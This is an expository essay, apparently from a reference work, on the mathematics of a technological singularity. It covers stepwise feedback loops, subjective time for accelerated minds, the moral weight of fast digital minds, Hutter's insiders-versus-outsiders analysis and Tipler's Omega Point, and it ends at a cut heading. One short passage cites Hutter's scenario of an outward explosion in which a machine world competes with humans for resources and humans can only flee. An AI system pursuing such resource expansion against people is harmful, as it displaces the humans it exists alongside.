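The singularity comes mainly from replacing the engineer, which puts the second $A$ into the equation. But it also requires the growth rate to be proportional to the engineer's intelligence. In Jones's terms, the model has $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=0$, so ideas never get harder to find. If the growth rate instead rises with the logarithm of the engineer's intelligence, the same replacement gives $dA/dt = kA\log A$ and no singularity. Records from the human period can't show whether the link is proportional or logarithmic. As Kendiukhov points out, the engineer's intelligence was constant throughout that period, so either link fits the old trend with a suitable $k$.

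### Loops that run in steps

In all these equations, each tiny improvement feeds back immediately. In practice, engineers have to design, train and deploy an AI system before it can help with the next one. In August 2026, Ord showed that this changes the conditions for a singularity.

Starting from $A=1$, the solution to the differential equation $dA/dt=A^2$ reaches infinity at $t=1$. If each loop takes one unit of time, the step-by-step version, $A_{n+1} = A_n + A_n^2$, has only reached 2 by then, followed by 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and about ten trillion. This growth is doubly exponential, but it never reaches infinity by a fixed date, because only a finite number of steps fit before that date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true of any $f$, however steep.

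The number of steps by a given date therefore has to become infinite, which is possible only if the steps get shorter. Let $T_n$ be the generation time of the $n$th loop, meaning the calendar time it takes, and let $\Delta A_n$ be the gain from it. For simplicity, suppose that the gains are always positive. Ord's theorem is that $A$ reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n \text{ is finite} \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n \text{ is infinite}$$

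Suppose both conditions hold, and let $t_\infty$ be the total time all the loops take. Because the gains have no finite total, for any level, however high, some loop takes $A$ past it. That loop ends before $t_\infty$ because the later loops also take time. So $A$ passes every level before $t_\infty$.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many loops end before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so $A$ is finite on that date. If the second condition fails, $A$ never exceeds its starting value plus the finite sum of the gains.

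Three sequences of generation times show how sharp the first condition is. All of them shrink towards zero.

| Length of the $n$th loop, in years | Time for 10 loops | Time for 1,000 loops | Time for a million loops | Time for all loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/2^n$ | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 year |
| $1/n^2$ | 1.55 | 1.644 | 1.645 | 1.645 years |
| $1/n$ | 2.93 | 7.49 | 14.39 | no finite total |

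In the last row, about 272 million loops fit into the first 20 years. By then each loop takes roughly a tenth of a second, but a singularity never occurs. Yudkowsky's series is of the first type and meets the condition, but the version with an extra month of manufacturing does not.

Large gains per loop cannot produce a singularity if the loops shorten too slowly. In one of Ord's two extreme examples, the $n$th loop takes $1/n$ units of time and multiplies $A$ by $2^A$, which would turn a value of 100 into about $10^{32}$ in a single loop, but there is no singularity. In the other, the $n$th loop takes $1/n^{1.01}$ units and adds only $1/n$ to $A$, yet $A$ reaches infinity after about 100.6 units of time, although halfway through that time it has risen by only about 69.

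In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) had found the same boundary in a continuous model, where computers with speed $V$ produce the world's knowledge $W$ at rate $V$. He first assumed that speed rises exponentially with knowledge, because the gains from independent inventions multiply, as when a better sorting method runs on a better chip layout that uses better circuits. He then decided that this was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete and searching a larger body of knowledge takes more computation.

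So he weakened the link, and found to his surprise that the singularity occurred even with $V=W^2$. Growth became exponential only when he reduced the link to $V=W$. He justified the square by supposing that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge.

In Ord's stepwise model, each generation adds one unit of knowledge and requires the same amount of computing. If speed grows linearly, so that the machines of generation $n$ are $n$ times as fast as the first, generation $n$ takes $1/n$ as long, and infinitely many generations take infinite time. If speed grows quadratically, generation $n$ takes $1/n^2$ as long, and infinitely many generations fit into a finite time.

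Ord concludes that a feedback loop that runs in steps normally produces growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity. In the continuous equations, such growth had looked like a curiosity. His conclusion follows if generation times cannot approach zero, which he thinks very likely. Doubling times can still shrink towards zero without a singularity. In the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, successive loops contain 1, 1.6, 2.8 and 5.4 doublings, so the average doubling time roughly halves with each loop and tends to zero, while the generation time stays the same. In Yudkowsky's series, the doubling time halves with each *doubling*, which is a much stronger condition.

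### Why growth data cannot settle the question

A quantity can grow at an ever-rising percentage rate and still be finite at every date. Suppose some measure of AI, $A$, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month. Then $A$ grows approximately as $e^{0.05t^2}$, with $t$ in months, which is about 1,300-fold in a year and three trillion-fold in two years. The growth law is $dA/dt \propto A\sqrt{\log A}$, which is weaker than $A\log A$.

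Growth doesn't reach infinity by a fixed date even if its rate grows exponentially. Kurzweil proposed a model in which existing knowledge and an exponentially growing stock of computing resources both speed up the growth of knowledge, making it doubly exponential. Sandberg asked why the resources should grow on a fixed schedule when more knowledge would presumably help to provide them. Adding that feedback gives the model a finite-time singularity. For a while, the rising growth rates would look much the same with or without it.

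Even perfect measurements of past progress cannot determine whether growth reaches infinity by a fixed date. They cover $A$ only from $A_0$ to the present level $A_1$, and the integral over that range is finite for every growth law. Whether the whole integral converges depends only on how $f$ behaves above $A_1$, and continuing $f$ as either $kA$ or $kA^2$ is consistent with the measurements.

Laws on opposite sides of the boundary can also be hard to tell apart in practice. If one quantity follows $r=1$ and another follows $r=1.01$, both starting at 5% growth a year, they differ by only 14% after a century, although only the second reaches infinity in finite time. Random shocks make the date of a runaway hard to predict. Kendiukhov simulated a case of hyperbolic growth in which the runaway comes after 25 periods if there are no shocks. When shocks were added, it came after about 25 to 180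 periods, and in some runs it had not come when the simulation ended at 200. Strong enough shocks made hyperbolic growth look exponential.

The elasticity can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which an AI system's computation is split between two necessary processes, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If each process uses half the computation at first, reducing one's use to nearly zero can at most double the efficiency of the whole system. Progress could accelerate sharply during that doubling, with an elasticity above 1, and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process.

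Extrapolation therefore always depends on an assumed form of the growth law. Ord would still count a measured elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also consider whether the elasticity is rising or falling, and how quickly and how far the generation time can shrink. For that reason, he suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training a model.

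## What subjective time is

A mind's inside clock adds up its thinking speed over calendar time. If $v(s)$ is the speed at calendar time $s$, the subjective time that passes between date 0 and date $t$ is

$$\tau(t) = \int_0^t v(s)\,ds$$

For an unaccelerated human, $v=1$ and the two clocks agree. At any other constant speed, the integral is $vt$. If the speed changes, each period adds its length multiplied by its speed, so six months at speed 1 followed by six months at speed 1,000 make 500.5 subjective years.

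The standard example is a mind that runs at a million times human speed. A calendar year has about 31.6 million seconds, so this mind experiences a subjective year in about 32 seconds of calendar time.

| Thinking speed | Calendar time for one subjective year | Subjective time in one calendar day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 1 day |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 27 years |
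| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 2,700 years |

Bostrom calls a system that can do what a human mind can do, only much faster, a "speed superintelligence". Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces an illustration from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which a software copy of a human brain runs at speed 10,000. The copy could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, which fits the table, since four hours would contain about four and a half years of thought. If a friend dropped a teacup, the copy could watch it fall for several subjective hours. That estimate is somewhat too long, because a one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds, or an hour and a quarter at that speed.

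The definition needs a unit of thinking. A copy of a brain goes through the same steps as the original, so $v$ is simply how many times faster it does so. But minds of different designs may have no common unit. The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, published in the journal *Noûs* in November 2025, likens comparing them to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. The growth argument can use a rough substitute, the time an unaccelerated researcher would need for the same work. But that figure also rises when a mind finds a shorter route to the answer, which is a gain in quality rather than speed.

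### Boredom, relativity and chip speeds

A bored person in a waiting room feels time drag but does not think ten times as much, so the inside clock hardly changes. Conversely, a fast mind would not necessarily feel that time was passing slowly. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, notes that people mostly perceive time through the change of some things relative to others, and that if everything sped up equally there would be no change. Days would feel ordinary to an accelerated mind in a virtual world that ran at the same speed as the mind.

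Emergencies are a partial exception. Mogensen cites a student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour and who felt that the few seconds before the car stopped lasted five minutes. Most people in the same interviews said their thoughts had sped up, so their internal clocks may really have run faster, though surely not the hundred or so times faster that the student's impression would require.

Relativistic time dilation is a different effect from the speedup of an accelerated mind, which does more thinking per tick of a watch beside it. A traveller close to the speed of light ages less than the people at home, but the traveller's watch and thoughts slow down together, so the amount of thinking per tick stays the same. Dilation also works in the wrong direction for a speed explosion, because the traveller gets less thinking time than the people at home. A mind could gain thinking time on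 the rest of humanity this way only if it stayed at home while everyone else travelled.

A digital mind's thinking speed depends on both the clock rate of its chip and the number of cycles each thought takes. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, digital components could be ten million times faster than neurons. A mind built from them would not necessarily think ten million times faster. On a chip with three billion cycles a second, a mind that needs three billion cycles for what a human thinks in one second runs at speed 1. If it needs only three thousand, it runs at speed 1,000,000.

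### One fast mind or a thousand copies

A thousand minds at speed 1 do as much thinking in a year as one mind at speed 1,000, but only one year of subjective time passes for each of them. Which finishes a task sooner depends on how much of the task must be done in order.

Suppose a task takes $T$ years of thought, and its longest chain of steps, each needing the result of the one before, takes $C$ of those years. The fast mind finishes in $T/1000$ years. The thousand copies need at least $T/1000$ years or $C$ years, whichever is longer, however well they divide the work. The table assumes that the copies lose no time to coordination.

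| Task, 1,000 years of work in total | One mind at speed 1,000 | 1,000 minds at speed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand unrelated problems of one year each | 1 year | 1 year |
| A tenth of the work forms a single chain | 1 year | at least 100 years |
| All of the work forms a single chain | 1 year | 1,000 years |
| A thousand year-long jobs that each need a body on site, with one body per mind | 1,000 years | 1 year |

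So a fast mind always does at least as well as a group of slower copies when the work is pure thinking. *Superintelligence 5* considers the objection that a group can combine people with different knowledge and approaches, and replies that a single fast system could try different approaches one after another. Copies do better when the work ties up a resource other than thinking, as in the last row.

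Sandberg gives simple examples of both kinds of problem. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions in a row on one processor, but only ten rounds with enough processors, because each round adds the numbers in pairs and halves how many are left. Calculating the paths of three bodies that attract one another can't be divided this way, because each position depends on the previous one.

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, define parallel and serial problems precisely. A problem is parallel if a circuit with a manageable number of components can solve it in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size, and inherently serial otherwise. In their example, many blanks in an easy Sudoku can be filled independently, but a hard puzzle requires a long chain of deductions, and extra processors do not help. They argue that mathematical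 reasoning and the simulation of physical systems are inherently serial in general. Their argument rests on the widely held but unproved assumption that some problems solvable in a reasonable number of steps cannot be made parallel. It also concerns the worst case, and they acknowledge that most instances in practice may have a parallel solution, or an approximate one that is good enough.

Experiments with AI agents show a similar split, although they measure success rather than time. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator achieved a relative gain of 80.8% over one agent. On a planning task in which each step constrained the next, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than one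 agent. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to coordination, which left less of the fixed budget for reasoning. A thousand copies with a full budget each would not be limited in quite the same way, but they would still have to pass results to one another.

Running a brain emulation faster does not obviously take more hardware than running more copies of it. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* reports Hanson's reasoning that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but about the same memory. One emulation at speed 1,000 would then need about as much computing power as a thousand at speed 1, but about a thousandth of the memory. The difficulty in reaching higher speeds is technical. Liu and colleagues point out that much of the progress in machine learning has come from running more operations in parallel, and it is easier to buy a thousand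 chips than one chip that is a thousand times faster.

If a runaway came from adding ever more researchers who think at human speed, as it can in Solomonoff's equations, their subjective time would match calendar time. A singularity four years away would be four years away for them too, so the horizon would not recede.

### Whether anyone has to be conscious

The growth argument depends only on a count of reasoning steps. If a machine does two years of chip design in one calendar year, the next chip arrives a year early whether or not the machine feels anything. The word "subjective" is slightly misleading here, because an engineer could read $\tau$ from a log file.

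Saying that a mind *lives through* a thousand years is a stronger claim, because it requires the machine to be conscious and its experience to keep pace with its processing. Kalish defends the second requirement in *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a draft based on a master's thesis in bioethics and posted on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Kalish starts from a "modest functionalist claim": when a brain or program reacts to something, the conscious experience of reacting goes with it. Suppose someone ran a conscious simulation at half speed while talking to it, but its experience continued at the original rate. The simulation would experience the end of the conversation before the other person reached it. Kalish considers this absurd and concludes that experience must slow down or speed up with the processing.

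The argument is persuasive, provided the simulation is conscious. Kalish also concedes that some process essential to experiencing time might be impossible to speed up, but sees no reason to think so except a wish to block the thought experiment.

### Whether a longer subjective life counts for more

Even if a fast mind experiences a thousand years in one, it does not follow that a thousand years' worth of good or bad has happened to it, and Mogensen denies that we have good reason to think it has. He argues that if two pains are equally intense and last equally long by the clock, the one that feels longer is not worse for that reason alone. This may matter a good deal, because Bostrom and the philosopher Carl Shulman have argued that digital minds could come to hold the vast majority of all wellbeing, partly because they could fit so much subjective time into a calendar year.

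Mogensen asks what the feeling of duration could be. On one theory, an event feels long when a person's thoughts run fast relative to the event. He finds this plausible as psychology but thinks the relative speed of thought doesn't in itself affect how bad a pain is. Racing thoughts may make a pain more intense, but the pain is then worse because it is more intense.

Another theory holds that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer if it contains more of them. Mogensen can see why the number of frames would matter only if there were unconscious gaps between them, so that a higher frame rate filled more of each second with pain. If frames and gaps start out equally long, closing every gap makes a minute of pain at most twice as bad, even for a mind at speed 1,000,000. The minute is worse because the pain takes up more clock time.

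Mogensen then addresses the thought experiment that persuades many people otherwise. Probes record all the activity in a woman's nervous system throughout her life, and after her death engineers run the recording as a conscious simulation, once in under an hour and once over decades. Both runs feel the same from the inside, so it is natural to conclude that they contain the same amount of joy and suffering. He replies by imagining a much simpler mind that has almost no memory and feels a constant pain, for one second in one case and two seconds in the other. Each moment $t$ of the shorter pain exactly matches moment $2t$ of the longer one, so the mind could never tell which it was having, yet the two-second pain is surely worse.

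Some defenders answer that both runs of the woman's life carry out the same computation, and that a computation in the abstract has no duration. Mogensen regards this lack of duration as a known shortcoming of abstract models of the mind, since real thinking takes time. In *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, his summary of an earlier version of the paper, he gives a 10–30% chance that animals differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally. The researcher Jason Schukraft had put it at 70%. Mogensen adds that his own view is not very stable.

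Kalish's reply begins with a thought experiment in which someone at an arcade lifts a headset off you and says that your whole life so far was a game lasting a few minutes. Few people would accept that their life had therefore mattered only as much as any other few minutes. Kalish thinks Mogensen's remark about racing thoughts misses such cases because it makes us picture a few thoughts speeding up while the person stays the same. If *all* of someone's thinking sped up, including their perception, their mind would no longer feel like it was racing, and the world would seem to move in slow motion.

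The draft then separates two ways of adding up a life. If $E(t)$ is how good or bad things are at time $t$, the usual sum is $\int E(t)\,dt$, which treats the person as a container for wellbeing. Kalish prefers to ask how much wellbeing happens *to someone*, which gives

$$\int E(t)\,T'(t)\,dt$$

where $T$ measures how much of the subject has gone by. If $T$ is the inside clock, $T'(t)$ is the thinking speed $v(t)$, and a minute of steady pain at speed 1,000 counts as a thousand minutes.

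The formula gives a way to count subjective time if thinking speed is the right weight, but it doesn't establish that it is. Kalish's best argument for the weight is a comparison with neuron firings. A brain that runs twice as fast gets through the same number of firings in half the time, and experience might add up in the same way. But it might also add up like the electricity a lamp uses, which depends on how long the lamp is on and not on how much happens in the room. Kalish reports Mogensen's main worry about the proposal, that people may be their feelings at least as much as their thoughts, and admits having no complete answer. Kalish also lists Mogensen's case of unchanging pain as an unsolved problem. The case is awkward for a measure that counts thinking, because there is nothing to count in a mind where nothing changes.

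### Minds that pause or wait

A paused mind has $v=0$, so its inside clock stops. If someone pauses it for a year and restarts it from the same state, no subjective time passes for it during that year. A mind that runs at speed 1,000,000 for one second in every million, and is paused otherwise, has an average speed of 1, so it does a century of thinking in a century.

Pauses also complicate the dispute about welfare. A commenter on Mogensen's summary pointed out that lowering a processor's clock rate lengthens the delay between rounds of signals without slowing the signals themselves. A slow simulation is then a fast one with many tiny pauses, which the commenter thought should matter no more than a period of unconsciousness. If so, the one-hour life and the decades-long life could contain the same amount of conscious experience even when measured by an ordinary clock. Mogensen notes in the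 published paper that someone who believes in unconscious gaps might reject the assumption that the two runs differ in this amount.

Waiting for data is harder to classify. Suppose a mind at speed 1,000 receives experimental results once a calendar day and needs one subjective day, or about 86 seconds, to work through them. If it switches itself off until the next batch, its inside clock advances one day per calendar day. If it stays awake, the clock advances a thousand days, 999 of them spent waiting. Its research output may be the same either way. The growth argument therefore depends only on the thinking that brings the next improvement closer, which can be a small part of the thinking a mind does.

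## The singularity seen from inside

The minds in Yudkowsky's four-year sum never wait for anything. They need two years of thinking to double the speed of their computers, and then they start on the next doubling at once. By the calendar, the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on. To move the sum to the inside clock, multiply each of these lengths by the speed at which the minds think during it:

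$$2 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 8 + \cdots = 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + \cdots$$

The minds live through infinitely many subjective years in four calendar years. After $n$ doublings of their speed, they have lived $2n$ subjective years, and $4/2^n$ calendar years remain.

| Doublings completed | Thinking speed | Years lived by the inside clock | Calendar time left |
|---|---|---|---|
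| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 years |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 years |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 46 days |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 1.4 days |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 40 | 2 minutes |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 60 | 0.12 seconds |

An engineer who joined the project at 30 would be 70 by the inside clock when two minutes remained on the outside clock. A calendar showing outside time would reach year 2 after the engineer had worked for two years, year 3 after four and year 3.5 after six, but it would never reach year 4.

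Chalmers's machines also become 10% more intelligent each time their speed doubles, so they reach infinite intelligence within the same four calendar years. In their own subjective time, their intelligence grows by 10% every two years, or just under 5% a year, which is no faster than some national economies grow.

Subjective time adds up more slowly than the word "infinite" suggests. One second before the date, the minds have lived about 54 years, and a billionth of a second before it, about 114. If the doublings continued until only $5 \times 10^{-44}$ seconds remained, the minds would have lived about 340 years. This interval is the Planck time, and current physical theories can't describe anything shorter. The rest of the minds' infinite subjective time falls within that last interval, so if the doublings stop any earlier, the minds gain only a few extra lifetimes.

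### The same growth law on two clocks

The result depends on how steeply thinking speed rises. Suppose it follows the power law

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = kv^r$$

with $v=1$ at the start, so that $k$ is the starting growth rate. In a short calendar time $dt$ the inside clock advances by $d\tau = v\,dt$. The growth of speed per subjective year is therefore

$$\frac{dv}{d\tau} = \frac{dv/dt}{d\tau/dt} = \frac{kv^r}{v} = kv^{r-1}$$

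Measuring growth in subjective time instead of calendar time lowers the exponent from $r$ to $r - 1$. Power-law growth reaches infinity in finite time only if its exponent is above 1. So speed becomes infinite at a fixed calendar date if $r$ is above 1, but after a finite subjective time only if $r$ is above 2.

The dates in the table assume a starting growth rate of 5% a year.

| $r$ | Speed by the outside clock | Infinite on the outside clock | Speed by the inside clock | Infinite on the inside clock | Years lived by the inside clock with one calendar day left |
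|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $e^{kt}$ | never | $1+k\tau$ (linear) | never | – |
| 1.5 | $(1-kt/2)^{-2}$ | year 40 | $(1+k\tau/2)^2$ (quadratic) | never | 584,000 |
| 2 | $(1-kt)^{-1}$ | year 20 | $e^{k\tau}$ (exponential) | never | 178 |
| 3 | $(1-2kt)^{-1/2}$ | year 10 | $(1-k\tau)^{-1}$ (hyperbolic) | year 20 | 19.7 |

When $r=1$, the singularity has no date on either clock, so there is nothing to recede. When $1<r\le 2$, it has a date for outsiders but not for insiders, which is exactly the receding horizon. When $r>2$, both clocks reach the singularity, but insiders wait longer. Their wait is $1/(k(r-2))$, which is 20 subjective years for $r=3$, 200 for $r=2.1$ and 2,000 for $r=2.01$. The corresponding calendar waits vary much less, at about 10, 18 and 20 years.

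The reason is how much thinking each doubling of speed takes. Under the power law, each doubling takes $2^{2-r}$ times as much thinking as the one before. If $r=2$, the amount stays the same, as in the four-year sum, so infinitely many doublings take infinitely long on the inside clock. If $r=3$, each doubling takes half as much thinking as the last. The first takes ten years, the next five, then two and a half, and the whole series takes twenty. A singularity therefore occurs on the inside clock only if a finite amount of thinking is enough to reach infinite speed.

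When $r=1.5$, growth looks quite different to insiders and outsiders. Successive doublings take 16.6, 23.4 and 33.1 subjective years, so insiders see a maturing technology whose percentage growth keeps falling. The same doublings take 11.7, 8.3 and 5.9 calendar years, so outsiders see a runaway. Insiders also experience far more subjective time than they would with a higher exponent, because they reach high speeds well before the end. With a day left, they think about 210 million times as fast as a human, compared with 60 times if $r=3$.

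The first three rows of the table come from Moravec's model, in which computers produce the world's knowledge. Knowledge $W$ accumulates at a rate equal to computer speed $V$, so $W$ is itself an inside clock. Moravec tried $V=W$, $V=W^2$ and $V=e^W$, which are linear, quadratic and exponential growth on that clock. For the last, he noted that speed grows as $e^t$, "a regular Moore's law", if people do the research at a steady pace, and as $-1/t$, with a singularity at $t=0$, if computers do it. Both formulas follow from $V=e^W$. They differ because knowledge grows steadily in calendar time when people do the research, but only on the inside clock when computers do it.

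### Which exponent to expect

Jones's theory of research suggests whether the exponent in a speed explosion would be above or below 2. If a fixed number of minds work on increasing their own speed, $v$, their research effort per calendar year is proportional to $v$, and his equation becomes $dv/dt \propto v^{2-\beta}$, where $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. On the inside clock this is $dv/d\tau \propto v^{1-\beta}$, the same equation that Jones would write for an ordinary research staff of constant size, because the minds work at an ordinary pace by their own clock.

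The singularity then arrives at a finite time on the outside clock if $\beta$ is below 1, but on the inside clock only if $\beta$ is negative, meaning that ideas get *easier* to find. In the earlier example of computer chips, where $\beta$ is 0.2 and thinking speed becomes infinite after 3.6 calendar years, speed grows only as the fifth power of time on the inside clock. After a century on that clock, the minds think about 33,000 times as fast as at the start, and the singularity is less than eight hours away on the outside clock.

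So as long as ideas don't get easier to find, a pure speed explosion has either a receding horizon or no singularity. But the minds may also become more intelligent, and then each doubling might take them less thinking than the last, which would push $r$ above 2.

Adding more minds could have the same effect. Suppose every improvement doubles both the speed of the minds and their number, and that twice as many minds get twice as much done. The first improvement takes two calendar years, the next six months and the next a month and a half, for an eventual total of two years and eight months. For each mind, these periods last two years, one year and six months, so it would reach the singularity after four years, the same sum as before but now in subjective time. The population's total thinking time would still be infinite, but no individual would experience all of it. The assumption that twice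 as many minds get twice as much done is generous, since many chains of reasoning can't be divided among them, and without it the exponent comes back down.

The horizon also recedes only if thinking speed itself grows without limit. If thinking speed levels off at 1,000 subjective years per calendar year while some other quantity, such as the quality of ideas, goes to infinity within one calendar year, the insiders reach the singularity after at most 1,000 subjective years.

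The same logic applies to feedback that runs in steps. Ord's "Zeno condition" requires infinitely many loops to fit into a finite time. It is named after the Greek philosopher whose runner must cover half the distance, then half the rest, and so on. The horizon recedes only if the generation times add up to a finite total on the calendar but an infinite total on the inside clock. If every generation needs one year of thought and the machines of generation $n$ are $n^2$ times as fast as the first, all the generations together last 1.645 calendar years, but each still lasts a year on the inside clock.

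### What insiders and outsiders would notice

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012), an AI theorist then at the Australian National University, assumed a society of software minds in a simulated world, running on computers whose power grows hyperbolically. He considered how this growth would look to the society's members, whom he called insiders, and to unaccelerated humans, whom he called outsiders.

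Suppose first that all the extra computing power goes into running the whole simulated world faster, including both minds and surroundings. Hutter concluded that the inhabitants could not recognise the change, because every clock they might use to detect it would speed up with them. Even their computers would seem no faster, because a calculation that finished in half the calendar time would still take the same subjective time.

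The speed $v$ compares two clocks, so insiders can observe its growth only if they can see something that has not sped up, such as an old computer or the outside world. They would see everything outside gradually slow down. In the four-year example, an outside day lasts 2.8 subjective years after 20 subjective years, and an outside second lasts 12 subjective days after 40. Hutter added that outsiders would seem slower "but not dumber". The insiders' infinite future would fit into a finite stretch of outside time, and they would see the outside world slow toward a standstill. This is true only for exponents up to 2, although Hutter ties it to hyperbolic growth in general. With $r=3$, the insiders would see the outside world stop after a finite subjective time.

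Extra computing power could also be used to run more minds instead of faster ones. In that case no individual would speed up, and Hutter thought no individual would become unboundedly intelligent. A larger society might still invent more per calendar year, just as an ant colony seems cleverer than a single ant. However, Hutter saw no clear evidence that groups make better decisions as they grow.

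A third possibility is to speed up the minds but not their surroundings. From each mind's point of view, observations then arrive less often, leaving more time to think about each one. Hutter expected this to improve decisions, up to some limit on how much anyone can do with a fixed amount of information. Speeding up only the surroundings has the reverse effect. To the mind, it is as if slow colleagues had begun to answer promptly.

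What outsiders see depends on where the computers get their matter. In an inward explosion, machines rebuild a fixed amount of matter into ever more efficient computers. For a while, outsiders could record events inside and play them back in slow motion. In the four-year example, with a day and a half left, they would be 16 years behind in their viewing even if they had done nothing but watch. Soon their recording equipment would be too slow as well. They might still measure the heat coming off the machines, but Hutter doubted that they would connect it with intelligence. He also argued from information theory that a society that wants to save memory will compress its data, and that perfectly compressed data is indistinguishable from random noise. Insiders could slow down to talk to outsiders, but they could convey information only as fast as a human brain can absorb it.

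An outward explosion, which converts more and more matter into computers of fixed efficiency, is the kind that is dangerous for outsiders. They would have to compete with the expanding machine world for resources, and Hutter thought they could probably only flee until it caught up with them.

Hanson, in *Hutter on Singularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, doubted that understanding would break off so sharply. Farming societies changed faster than the foragers outside them, and industrial cities faster than the farmers outside them. In both cases outsiders found the newcomers harder to follow as change sped up, but there was no point at which understanding became impossible. He also pointed out that industry has doubled its output many times and left most farmland in place. These are reasonable objections to any claim about a sudden break. They have less force near the date in the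 four-year example, because the insiders live through 14 subjective years in about 34 hours of outside time, while farmers and factory workers thought no faster than their neighbours.

Hutter asked in what sense an intelligence explosion would have happened if insiders noticed nothing and outsiders saw only noise. A speed explosion would still have happened by definition, because the computers would perform more operations per calendar second. He expected insiders to keep enjoying progress at a normal subjective pace.

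Hutter compared a speed explosion to a fall into a black hole, with the roles reversed. An astronaut who falls in crosses the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns, and hits the singularity after a finite time by their own watch. To a distant observer, the astronaut seems to slow down and takes infinitely long to disappear. In a speed explosion, the singularity takes infinitely long to arrive for the participants but only a finite time for outside observers.

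A short blog post, *The event horizon is near*, reverses the black hole analogy. It proposes that Kurzweil's singularity is really an event horizon, which looks like a singularity from a fixed position outside but always appears further down to someone falling in. The faller's view is a good image of a limit to foresight that moves ahead. But the faller's watch shows a finite time at the crossing, so the image does not carry over to the infinite subjective time of the four-year sum.

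### Tipler's Omega Point

A speed explosion on Earth would always have outsiders, but the Omega Point, a proposed end of the universe, would have none. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, Tipler (2007) argued that the universe must eventually stop expanding, collapse and end in a single point. The collapse would take a finite amount of proper time, the time an ordinary clock carried along would measure, but Tipler expected life to have infinitely many experiences before the end.

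Infinitely many experiences need an unlimited supply of energy, which Tipler took from the collapse of the universe. Gravitational energy is negative, and in a closed universe it exactly cancels all the positive energy. As the universe shrinks towards zero size, gravitational energy falls without limit, so the energy available to life can rise without limit while the total stays at zero. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who summarised the result as a universe finite in space and time but with unlimited memory, computing steps and usable energy.

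Tipler imagined a clock that ticks whenever light completes a trip around the universe. The trips get shorter as the universe shrinks, and infinitely many fit in before the end. He thought the number of experiences life has was an even better measure of time. He called this "experiential time" and considered it more appropriate than proper time near the Omega Point.

Shrinking alone does not produce infinitely many ticks. In the standard equations for a closed universe full of radiation, the size near the end falls as the square root of the time left. The ticking rate rises just as thinking speed does with $r=3$. It becomes infinite at the end, but the total number of ticks is finite, and light does not get around the universe even once. Tipler therefore needed life to steer the collapse so that light can circle the universe first in one direction and then in another, without end.

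Physicists have disputed whether information could grow without limit in such a place. George Ellis and David Coule argued that it could not, because Jacob Bekenstein's upper bound on the information in a region falls to zero as the region shrinks to nothing. *Genesis*, a later defence of the theory, replies that the bound cannot take that form near the end, because a bound of that form would violate the second law of thermodynamics long before the universe reached the temperatures at which physicists expect known laws to fail.

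A more serious difficulty is that the Omega Point requires the universe to collapse, but astronomers discovered in 1998 that its expansion is accelerating. Tipler accepted that his theory would be false if the acceleration continued forever. He predicted that future life would stop it by turning matter into energy throughout the universe, with the help of other civilisations in regions that our descendants can never reach. Nothing observed so far supports this prediction, so the Omega Point is a poor guide to how the universe will end, although it is still a good example of the two clocks.

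It also differs from the four-year sum in that the whole universe takes part in the collapse, so nobody is left outside to see the date arrive. In Sandberg's words, "there is literally no 'after'".

### Whether a change of clock removes the singularity

Black holes once posed a similar problem. When Karl Schwarzschild published his mathematical description of a black hole in 1916, the equations had a singularity at the event horizon. Ord recounts that physicists took decades to establish that this was only a *coordinate singularity*, produced by how they measured position and time. The singularity at the centre of the black hole is an *essential* one, which no choice of coordinates removes. Ord applies the distinction to measures of AI. If a system's average time between failures goes to infinity, that may mean only that its success rate has reached 100%.

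By this standard, the singularity in the four-year sum has some claim to be a coordinate singularity. On the inside clock, speed is finite at every moment and there is no last moment before the date. Changing the clock therefore removes the infinity, at least for everyone who lives by the new clock. Changing the units, by counting doublings instead of speed, would not remove it, because Ord shows that if a quantity reaches infinity by some date, so does its logarithm. Someone who thinks the future matters only through what people experience could reasonably say that the infinity never happens to anyone.

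But the comparison with black holes also supports the opposite conclusion. By a distant observer's clock, the astronaut never crosses the event horizon. Physicists conclude only that this clock cannot assign the crossing a time, and they switch to coordinates that continue past it. In a speed explosion, the inside clock has this limitation. It runs to infinity before year 5 on the calendar, so it cannot assign a time to a date that other people reach. Switching to the inside clock therefore leaves that date out of the description but does not stop it from arriving.

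This objection holds only if something has not accelerated. The Omega Point has no such thing, but an AI built on Earth would exist alongside many, including people, power stations and the Sun.

#### Insiders at different speeds

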